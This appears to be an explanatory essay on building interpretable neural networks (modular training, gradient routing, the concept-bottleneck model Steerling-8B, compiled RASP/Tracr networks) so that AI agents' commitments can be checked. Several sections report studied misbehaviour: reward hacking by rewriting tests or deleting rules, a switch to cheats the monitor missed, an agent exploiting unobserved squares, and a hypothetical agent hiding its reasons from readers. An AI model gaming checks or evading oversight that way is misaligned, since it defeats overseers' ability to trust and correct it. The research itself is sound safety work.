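The simplest way to make a network modular is to add a penalty during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) showed that this could make simple feed-forward networks more modular with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced a variant inspired by the brain, which places each neuron at a point in space and penalizes long connections. This variant produced modular networks for many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the idea to networks that learn to choose actions.

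Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into groups. They define clusterability as the sum of the squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If the weights inside groups are 3 and 3 and the weights between groups are 1 and 1, clusterability is 18/20, or 0.9. They used an algorithm to search an ordinarily trained image classifier for the best split into two groups. The split it found scored about 0.6, while a random split would score 0.5. They then trained networks to both reduce the usual error and raise clusterability.

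One of these networks sorted pictures into ten kinds, such as ships and deer, using four modules. The researchers switched on one module at a time to see what it was sufficient for, then switched off one at a time to see what it was necessary for. One module was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. Networks trained without the penalty needed circuits with 61 percent more parameters on average.

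The largest network they tried was GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text while dividing its feed-forward blocks into four modules. About 30 percent of their test samples relied on all four modules after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1 percent after modular fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it sounds, because the researchers measured reliance by counting how many of the four modules failed on each sample when running alone. A low count means that most of the modules could handle the sample unaided, which suggests that the modules had duplicated abilities or that the undivided attention layers did much of the computation. If the abilities are duplicated, a reader could inspect the wrong copy.

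Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they tried. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition with every component fully separated. But in GPT-2 Small, most layers could be only partly separated before performance suffered, and the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks generally allowed less separation than the input matrices.

High clusterability does not rule out leakage. Because the measure squares the weights, small connections between modules hardly affect it. If the two crossing weights in the example shrank from 1 to 0.1, clusterability would rise to 0.999. But a weight of 0.1 with an activation of 50 adds 5 to the receiving unit, while a weight of 3 with an activation of 1 adds only 3.

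### Confining what a network learns to chosen weights

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which examples. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on an example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask value of 1 allows the update and 0 blocks it. The whole network can still process every example, because the mask only restricts which weights learn from it.

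Their first test used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. To check whether one half held any information about the digits assigned to the other, they trained a new decoder on that half alone. The decoder reconstructed the digits assigned to its half but produced nearly the same blur for all the others. This is a stricter check than switching a module off, because the new decoder would have found information that the original network stored there but didn't use.

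In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 word-pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those neurons. The prediction error rose by 1.69 on a set of texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deleted neurons had also been contributing to predictions on ordinary text. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. Compared with its level before the deletion, the error was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Most of that gap remained when they excluded the 20 routed word-pieces from the error calculation.

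The last result illustrates what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned to handle labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones. The network then makes fewer errors on those examples, so there is less training pressure on its other neurons to learn the same thing. Absorption matters for commitments because nobody can label every training example that teaches an agent something about cheating.

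In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how far absorption limits leakage. They trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block for Spanish. They left some Spanish text unlabelled so that it could update the whole network. After deleting the reserved parts, they estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to match the remaining network's ability in the language.

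In one run, the network read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. What it retained after deletion was equivalent to learning from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 percent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Removing the labelled Spanish from the training data instead would have resulted in 100 percent leakage by this definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

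Shilov and colleagues also isolated knowledge of biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the deleted knowledge took retraining on 92 million tokens of biology, as many as for a model that had never seen biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. After a standard method of unlearning, it took 13 million. Their model needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same quality on other subjects. They caution that they measured prediction error, which may not show what a model can do in practice.

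### What remains after removing a module

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each specialized subject its own small module next to a large shared core. A module runs only when the developer switches it on. They compared this with training a separate model for each combination of subjects, without the unwanted data. They measure performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. The table gives results for a 26-million-weight model trained on children's stories, with one category of story kept and another removed.

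| | General stories | Category kept ("Alien Encounters") | Category removed ("A Deadline or Time Limit") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate models without the data** | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| **One model with removable modules** | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Removing the module worked as well as never training the model on that category. But the model was still as good at the removed category as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training, because it had learned most of what it takes to write about deadlines from other stories. A negotiating agent without its defection module would likewise keep its general knowledge of bargaining, partners and payoffs, and might use it to work out how to cheat.

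Roland and colleagues also let developers adjust leakage. Data for a specialized subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the core with a probability that the developers choose. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but less modular. The probability was 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 in a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The larger model still matched separately trained ones in the abilities it kept and lost. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results stayed close to those of data filtering, and the gap between removed and retained abilities widened with size.

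### Separating an agent's conduct

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to decisions than the work on languages and subjects. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. They wanted it to go to diamonds, but the training signal distinguished the two only at squares under oversight, and the agent's input showed which squares those were. An agent trained with rewards and penalties alone learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts elsewhere.

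The alternative policy had two modules and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the agent reached a square under oversight, training updated only the module for that kind of square and taught the gate to select it. Afterwards the researchers used the diamond module alone. With 5 percent of squares under oversight, this policy did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. Removing the ghost module changed where the agent went, which showed that the separation was functional. Cloud and colleagues note that the method works only if the remaining module can act coherently alone, which won't always be true.

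*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on its task. Ward, Hu and colleagues added two small sets of neurons to each layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it supplied both its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

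Penalizing what the monitor spotted stopped the first trick, but the model then deleted the rule on about 26 percent of its attempts. With routing, the model kept its reward, and flagged attempts updated only one of the two added sets. The model used the first trick on up to 38 percent of attempts before that set was deleted. After the deletion, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. A version with the same two sets but no routing still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

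This success was partly because the undetectable tricks never emerged, since the model was already earning its reward with the first trick. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much undetected cheating would leak. In six simpler tasks with a model of 135 million weights, undetected cheating occurred in some cases, and routing still gave the lowest rate of cheating among the methods tested.

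In the largest test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the resulting model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas the original model and one trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30 percent. Without that prompt, cheating was rare under most methods and the differences between them were unclear. They did only one training run per method.

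Ward and colleagues report that routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did, because useful skills can end up in the set that developers delete. Cheating can also remain after the deletion if what the deleted set learned from detected tricks doesn't carry over to other tricks. They found only weak evidence of absorption, because the updates in exploratory runs did not divide between the two sets as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

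Routing also has a limitation for readers that none of these tests addresses. It happens during training, and the finished weights don't show whether the developer routed the right examples. To run an ablation afterwards, a reader needs the removed module, which the developer may not share. The remaining network is usually dense, so the reader knows that the developer removed a behaviour but may not be able to read what is left.

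### Mixtures of experts built for interpretability

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Experts that the router doesn't select contribute nothing on that token, so a reader can ignore them. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that this gives a computation a clear path to trace, but complicates training and may make models less flexible.

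*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) begins with experiments on small transformers that read records of chess games, chosen because the true state of the board is known. The researchers scored each network from 0 to 1 by how well its best single neurons detected facts about the board. Making the hidden layers four times wider gave a score of 0.53. A sparse autoencoder attached to the narrower network scored 0.45, with about as many parameters in total. Having fewer neurons active at once usually raised the score too, although the sparsest networks didn't always score best.

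A mixture of experts is mathematically equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are off, so Yang and colleagues built MoE-X on that design. They used ReLU units inside each expert to keep more neurons at zero, and a router that picks the experts it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. They report that MoE-X predicts better than GPT-2 and that its neurons are easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features.

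The chess score measures whether neurons have recognizable meanings, not what the model loses when someone removes an expert, so it provides no estimate of leakage. The router also chooses experts for their sparsity rather than their subject, so two wordings of the same offer could go to different experts, and a reader could not assume that one expert handles all decisions about cooperation. Monet, an earlier design that Golechha and colleagues mention, trains experts to specialize in different types of input without people assigning the types.

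### Trustworthy modules in untrustworthy agents

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes some promise in agents that use different strategies in different situations, since each strategy would be smaller and easier to trace than a general intelligence. But a reader would also have to understand the higher-level judgment that chooses among them. The post also raises the concerns that modules could be misused and that reasoning may not be separable into modules, and in support it notes that human brains are probably quite modular without being transparent.

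The leakage results partly address the doubt that reasoning can be separated. Training can confine a language, a subject or a habit of cheating mostly to chosen weights, with little of it learned elsewhere, and in Shilov's and Roland's experiments the separation persisted or improved as networks grew. But removing a story category showed how much a network can do with general knowledge alone, and cooperation depends on such knowledge far more than Spanish does. Average prediction error is also a poor measure of rare events. If a second mechanism takes over in one deal in 10,000, a reader who tries 1,000 deals has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

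An agent can misuse a module that correctly implements its rule, even without leakage. Suppose the rule is to cooperate whenever the partner has signed an agreement, and another part of the agent supplies the input for whether the partner has signed. If that part outputs "not signed" whenever the agent would gain by defecting, the module follows its rule but the agent breaks its promise. Ablation would miss this because the module is necessary for the decision.

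Training can produce such a detour without anyone intending it. The grid agent learned to seek ghosts where there was no oversight, and the penalized Qwen model learned the tricks that its monitor missed. If developers froze an honest decision module and trained the rest of the agent for profit, training would reward any distortion of the module's inputs that led to profitable cheating. They could use gradient routing to stop the profit signal from updating the weights that report facts to the module, but those weights might still pick up a bias from other training.

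A module can therefore support a commitment only if its interface, the set of connections through which it receives information and acts, provides four guarantees:

1. The module gets the facts it needs from a source that the rest of the agent can't alter, such as the partner's signed message itself.
2. Nothing else can set the committed action. Every connection that bypasses the module has a weight of exactly zero, since a small weight can carry a large signal.
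3. The module runs in every situation the commitment covers, and no learned router can hand the decision to another part.
4. The rest of the agent can't undo the action afterwards, for example by cancelling a payment that the module approved.

A reader can check the second guarantee by listing connections, though a proof that outside units cannot affect the output would be stronger. Penalties on connections only approximate the guarantee unless they drive the weights that cross the module's boundary to zero, as in the modular addition network. The guarantee is harder to achieve in a transformer because every block writes to the same residual stream. Making the decision in a separate small network, and using ordinary software to pass its output to the outside world, avoids that problem and can also provide the third guarantee.

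The first guarantee is easy to provide when the facts are simple records, such as a signature or a completed payment. It is much harder when it depends on whether a partner acted in good faith, because judging that requires the general abilities that the module was supposed to exclude.

The 2020 post also suggests that agents could understand one another better if copies of the same internal modules became common. Readers could then inspect a standard decision module once and recognize it wherever it appeared, but they would still have to check the interface in each agent that used it.

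## Experiments with concept bottlenecks at scale

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit stands for an idea that people can name, such as "contract law" or "formal tone". The network's prediction has to pass through these units, so a bottleneck would give readers a list of named reasons for a decision. Without one, a reader who finds the module that makes the decision may still have to interpret its dense weights.

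Researchers first built bottlenecks into small networks with short lists of concepts. The developer Guide Labs then built one into a much larger network, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the model and argue that interpretability does not have to become more expensive as networks grow.

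### Named and unnamed concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. The network first turns an input *x* into a list of concept activations, *c = φ(x)*, and then predicts the answer from that list alone, *y = ψ(c)*. Training jointly reduces the gap between *c* and labels that say which concepts are present, and the gap between the prediction and the right answer. If *ψ* is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts.

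No list of names covers everything that matters, and a strict bottleneck throws the rest away. The survey of readable architectures by Gao and colleagues reports that such networks often lose accuracy for this reason. Later designs therefore add a channel *u* of "unknown" concepts, which the network learns without labels:

*x → (c, u) → y*

An extra training penalty discourages *u* from repeating what *c* already contains. The survey classes this kind of side channel as trading some fidelity for capability. People reading the network's commitments can also miss some of the reasons for its output, because those reasons can now be unnamed.

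### The library of concepts

Training Steerling-8B required labels for the concepts that might appear in more than a trillion tokens of text. Madsen and colleagues had an existing language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent clusters, and merged near-duplicates. Adding a few short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and alignment brought the total to 33,732. They then trained a smaller network to apply the labels and used it to annotate the whole training corpus.

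Since a language model had named the clusters, the researchers checked the names with people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognizable concept in 55 percent of cases and judged 17 percent incoherent. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, against 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. The names are mostly sensible, but this study only compared them with text and did not test whether a unit inside Steerling-8B represents the concept it is named after.

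### Taking an output score apart

Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens, and in training it practises restoring tokens that the training program has hidden. The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It receives the hidden state *h*, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and splits it into three parts:

*h = k̂ + û + ε*

The first part, *k̂*, is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept contributes a fixed direction, learned in training, multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from *h*. The second part, *û*, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the other two don't capture. In the finished network, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each token.

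The output layer gives every possible token *y* a score by multiplying *h* with that token's own list of weights, *W_y*. This operation is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

*score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent is choosing between the words "accept" and "refuse". The concept "contracts" has an activation of 0.9 and a strength of 1.0 for both words, so it adds 0.9 to each. The concept "friendly tone" has an activation of 0.5, with a strength of 1.0 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse".

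| Part of the score | "accept" | "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Named: "contracts" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Named: "friendly tone" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Remainder | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **4.4** | **4.7** |

If "accept" and "refuse" were the only two options, the network would choose "refuse" with a probability of about 57 percent. A reader who looked only at the named concepts would have expected "accept". Adding the unnamed concepts makes this wrong forecast more confident, with scores of 5.0 for "accept" and 4.2 for "refuse", or about 69 percent for "accept". The remainder is small for both words, but it changes the outcome to "refuse".

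Madsen and colleagues are right that this decomposition is exact. But the remainder is by definition whatever makes the sum equal *h*, so any set of directions, even random ones, would give an exact decomposition. With the remainder included, the module passes the *h* it received to the output layer unchanged. The explanation is useful only if the remainder is small and the names are accurate, and both depend on training.

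Several training measures push the network to rely on its concepts rather than on the remainder, the information those concepts don't capture. The training program deletes the remainder in 10 percent of cases at first and 30 percent later, so that the network learns to manage without it. One penalty pushes the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and another discourages overlap between the two groups. Early in training, the program also replaces the network's named activations with the correct labels, then gradually stops. This should prevent concept leakage, in which the activations pick up extra information that helps prediction but has nothing to do with the name.

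### How the developers measured interpretability

The developers tracked four metrics. Concept loss is the error in detecting which concepts a passage contains. Independence loss measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Concept contribution is the share of each score's magnitude that comes from the named and unnamed concepts together. Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most.

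| Metric | After pretraining | After further training on maths, code and text | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The remainder therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the scores' magnitude in the base version and 11 percent in the version trained to follow instructions. It is also 11 percent for each word in the invented example. The metric combines named and unnamed concepts, and in that example the named ones supply only a quarter of the magnitude for "accept". A high value on the metric therefore does not show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

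The metric can also mislead because it counts the size of each contribution but not its sign. If the named concepts added 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the remainder added 1, the total score of 1 would come entirely from the remainder. The concepts' share under the metric would still be 10/11, or 91 percent.

In one trial, the developers trained small test networks that differed only in how often the training program kept supplying the correct labels. When it stopped supplying them altogether during pretraining, alignment stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when it kept supplying them half of the time. Capability was the same in both cases, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed that the concept names had become much less accurate.

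### Whether the cost grows with scale

To find out whether concepts hinder larger networks more, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of networks. One predicted the next token, as most language models do, and another filled in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. The other two were the same designs with the concept module added. For each family, at each of four computation budgets, they trained networks of four to six sizes, giving larger networks less text so that all used about the same amount of computation. They then fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest error at each budget.

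The table converts their fitted results into the percentage by which the lowest error falls when computation grows tenfold.

| Design | Plain | With concept module |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | 13% | 15% |
| Fills in hidden tokens | 11% | 15% |

If the penalty grew with scale, the right-hand column would be smaller than the left. It is larger, but the developers do not claim that concepts help. The library is the same size in every network, so it makes up about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest one and puts that network at a disadvantage. Part of the faster improvement comes from this disadvantage shrinking as the networks grow. In Steerling-8B, the module takes up only about 4 percent of the weights. The developers conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset on scaling, whereas weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones.

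The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these, so it tests how well the fitted curve extrapolates. The curve predicted an error of 2.61, and the actual error was fairly close but worse, at 2.72.

Predictions for still larger networks are much less certain. For the hidden-token design with concepts, the developers' 90 percent interval for the error that would remain with unlimited computation runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. The results give good reason to doubt that the penalty grows quickly at the sizes they trained, but they don't establish what happens in a network hundreds of times larger than Steerling-8B.

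In the developers' smaller networks, all four interpretability metrics improved with computation. Results from Steerling-8B give this trend mixed support. The developers report that its independence loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 their first formula predicted from computation alone. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by their second formula, which treats network size and amount of text separately and fitted the small networks better. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, and again during instruction training.

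### Benchmarks against other networks

The developers compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The first column shows average scores on seven standard tests before instruction training, and the second shows average scores on six tests, some of them different, after it, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
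|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other networks average 57.8 and Steerling-8B is about 11 percent behind, in line with the developers' claim of roughly 10 percent. After it, they average 45.4 and Steerling-8B is 26 percent behind. The gap is especially wide on grade-school mathematics, where Steerling-8B scored 49 percent and LLaMA3 scored 78 percent.

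These comparisons don't show how much readability itself reduces performance, because the networks also differ in data, training methods and computation. For example, Steerling-8B's developers attribute the fall in its general knowledge late in pretraining to a schedule that hid tokens too aggressively, and its poor results in mathematics and code to too little of either in the data. Comparing it with a network trained the same way but without the concept module would give a cleaner measure.

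Guide Labs produced all of these results itself, including the interpretability scores. It has released the base and instruction-trained models along with tools for examining them, so outsiders can repeat the measurements. The most useful independent test for commitments would count how often the remainder or the unnamed concepts change an individual decision, instead of reporting their average share.

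### What a reader gains

Some of what a reader learns from the module holds for every input, because each concept's direction is part of the weights and its activation cannot exceed 1. In the invented example, "friendly tone" can never add more than 1.0 to the score of "accept". A committer could use this to show that a concept such as "bribe offered" never pushes the agent towards accepting, even on untested messages.

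The guarantee is narrow, though. Information about the bribe could still reach the output through unnamed concepts or the remainder, and the equations don't limit the remainder in the same way. Coverage requires that nothing else can override the readable part, but a remainder that averages 11 percent can override it whenever two options are close.

The decomposition also covers only the last step. The 32 transformer layers that produce *h*, and the computations behind each activation, are as dense as in any other network. If the concept "partner broke the agreement" becomes active, a reader can see its effect on the next word but not why the network activated it. As with a decision module, the reasons can look honest even when they depend on a false view of the facts.

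A steering experiment by Madsen and colleagues shows that the last step can be only loosely tied to the layers before it. Steering means changing a network's output by editing its internal state. They added a concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers and checked whether the text came to express the concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however large the edit, and the direction through which a concept influenced the output was often not one that the concept's own detector recognized. The developers explain that the network's training had never included such edits. They added short training phases to teach it to respond, and the average rating for how strongly the text expressed the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

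Madsen and colleagues describe this kind of interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and don't claim to have made the whole network understandable. They say that a developer should always report the unexplained remainder. When they removed the remainder from small test networks, the concept contribution rose to 100 percent by construction, but the prediction error stayed well above that of networks with a remainder. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, fell from about 36 to 31 percent. They kept the remainder because they did not know how this loss in performance would change at larger scale.

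The small, fixed offset applies to a network that can bypass its concepts. Performance was clearly worse when the developers closed the bypass, and they did not include that stricter version in the scaling study.

The library is also limited for reading commitments because its concepts mostly describe topics. Science accounts for 38 percent of them, and only 8 labels concern what the developers call alignment-relevant categories. An honest lawyer's letter about fraud could activate a unit that detects text about deception, so the activation would not show that the agent is deceiving someone. A developer could add concepts for promises, betrayal and retaliation, but would need examples of agents doing these things as well as documents that discuss them.

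The developers suggest that future training could reward an agent for the concepts it uses to decide, as well as for its output. This could backfire, because an agent rewarded for showing good reasons might learn to keep its other reasons in the unnamed channel. When Ward and colleagues penalized the tricks that their monitor could detect, their model switched to one that the monitor could not detect.

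### Must readability cost capability?

People who doubt that making a model readable must reduce its accuracy often start from Rudin's argument that a given task has many equally good models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. According to Madsen and colleagues, later work showed that these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures. If so, a developer could look for a readable model in the set instead of accepting whatever training produces.

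However, a large set may contain no readable model, and if it does, the developer has to be able to find it. The argument is most convincing where the inputs already have clear meanings, such as a borrower's income and past defaults. It is weaker for language, where nobody can list in advance everything a good prediction depends on.

Madsen and colleagues draw a different lesson from the Rashomon set. Two models with almost the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations, so a post-hoc explanation may describe an accident of one training run. If the concept library is fixed before training, every run's explanations use the same vocabulary. This would help a reader who meets many agents, although two runs could still encode different information in their unnamed channels.

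Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They derive designs from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time:

1. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means. If an edit makes an object larger in the user's eyes, the model's "size" concept must rise too.
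2. Fixing the concepts must fix the output, so that nothing outside them affects the prediction.
3. The model may combine concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

A reader could test the first of these premises on Steerling-8B by editing a message to give stronger evidence that a partner has signed an agreement, then seeing whether the matching activation rises. The model falls short on the second, since two inputs with identical named activations can lead to different outputs. Whether it meets the third is debatable, because up to 160 concepts can contribute to a single score.

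Barbiero and colleagues also distinguish between encouraging a property during training and building it into the architecture. Training encourages a property on the examples it uses, whereas an architecture can guarantee it on every input, even those unlike the training data. A promise about situations nobody has seen therefore needs a property that the architecture guarantees. Steerling-8B has the additive sum built into its architecture, but the accuracy of its names and the small size of its remainder come from training.

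They report that language models built on their theory perform as well as equivalent opaque ones while remaining interpretable. The theory also allows for an uninterpretable remainder and for shielding the interpretable part from it. For someone reading a model's commitments, whether the trade-off between performance and interpretability disappears depends on how much the remainder can determine the model's output.

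In their survey, Gao and colleagues write that models that were transparent by construction have usually lacked the power for complex language tasks, but that recent work shows transparency and power "need not be mutually exclusive". They still see drawbacks in most designs. Tying units to human concepts carries what they call an alignment tax, since it may limit what the network can express or require extra labelling. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace single weights with curves that people can plot and inspect, often need much more computation and do worse than ordinary networks as they grow.

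Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different standards. Attaching a partial explanation to the last layer appears to reduce performance very little. Because it requires so little sacrifice, it would be a poor costly signal, and the reader would have to rely on inspecting the network. Requiring named concepts to determine the whole output of a general language model is much more demanding, and the results from Steerling-8B's test networks suggest that it still reduces performance substantially. Making a commitment readable rarely requires this for the whole output. For example, a promise to pay once the goods have arrived depends on a few facts that people already have names for, and a model is most likely to be readable without losing performance when the decision is that simple.

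## Rules compiled into network weights

A developer could write a simple commitment, such as a promise to pay once the goods have arrived, as a short program and use a compiler to convert it into weights. The compiler calculates every weight instead of training the network, so a reader can study the program without having to work out what training produced.

### A programming language that matches the transformer

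Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. A RASP program handles sequences that hold one value for each position in the text. It has three main kinds of operation:

- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, for example by adding 1 to it. A transformer's feed-forward blocks do this work.
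- *Select* compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition. This corresponds to the pattern of an attention head.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does. If a position has marked the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, it receives 15.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops that run longer for some inputs than for others.

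Weiss and colleagues' software worked out how many layers and attention heads a program needs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that also produces the weights. The compiler lists a program's operations, works out every value each one can produce, and turns each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block. It then arranges these in layers and fills in the weight matrices. Every variable gets its own channels in the residual stream, so the compiled network has no superposition.

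### One commitment, step by step

Take the commitment "cooperate if and only if the other player's last move was cooperation". The network reads a record that begins with a start marker, lists the other player's past moves as C or D, and ends with a question mark, where the network must give its own move. The rule takes three lines, here in a loose version of RASP:

```
previous  = select(positions, positions, key == query - 1)
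last_move = aggregate(previous, symbols)
action    = "C" if last_move == "C" else "D"
```

Suppose the record is start, C, D, question mark. A slightly simplified version of Tracr's construction handles it as follows:

1. The input layer gives every symbol and every position its own channel and sets the matching channels to 1. At the end of this record, the channels for "question mark" and "position 3" are on (counting from 0).
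2. The attention head holds a table of positions, with a 1 wherever one position comes just before another. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so position 3 gives a score of 100 to position 2 and zero to the rest. The head converts the scores into shares of attention, and each wrong position gets a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
3. The head copies the symbol it finds, D, into a new set of channels that hold the last move.
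4. The feed-forward layer works as a lookup table, with one neuron for each symbol that can come before the question mark. The neuron for D switches on and adds 1 to the output for defecting.

For records of up to three moves, this takes 14 channels and 20 nonzero weights. Eight of the weights find the right position, six copy the symbol and six hold the table. Only three symbols can come before the question mark, so a reader can check every case:

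| Symbol before the question mark | Rule as stated | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| C | cooperate | cooperate |
| D | defect | defect |
| Start marker | defect | cooperate |

If the same design handled records of 20 moves, someone who could only run the network would have to try more than a million records to cover them all. Reading the weights shows that only the last symbol matters.

The table also shows a mistake in the commitment. On the first move there is no earlier cooperation, so the rule as stated defects, and two agents that both follow it would defect in every round. The corrected rule, called tit for tat, cooperates on the first move. But if one agent's record wrongly shows a defection, that agent defects, the other defects in response, and the two then take turns defecting. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

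Compilation also helps a reader check that the weights match the program. If the compiler always produces the same weights from the same program, the reader can compile the published program and compare the result with the committer's network. Tennenholtz's copy check, which is too fragile for separately trained networks, could therefore work for two networks compiled from the same program.

### Limits on what a compiler can write

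Tracr can't represent probabilities, so a developer could not use it to commit an agent to cooperating 90 percent of the time. This matters little for most commitments, since unpredictable choices make an agent harder to trust anyway. The fixed table of positions is more of a problem, because the example network would need a table of 1,001 positions to decide its move in round 1,000.

Tables also grow quickly when a rule depends on several facts. Tracr gives a lookup table one row for every combination of values, so five facts with ten possible values each would take 100,000 rows. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that store only the rules a program needs, such as "if the goods have arrived and the invoice matches, pay". Its largest example program solves SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program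 has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

ALTA also allows loops, by running the same layer repeatedly. It can refer to positions by their relative distance, so "one place back" works for a record of any length. The loops make some networks very deep, with up to 512 layers for the longest SCAN commands. ALTA still has limited support for arithmetic on continuous quantities, and like Tracr it can't output probabilities.

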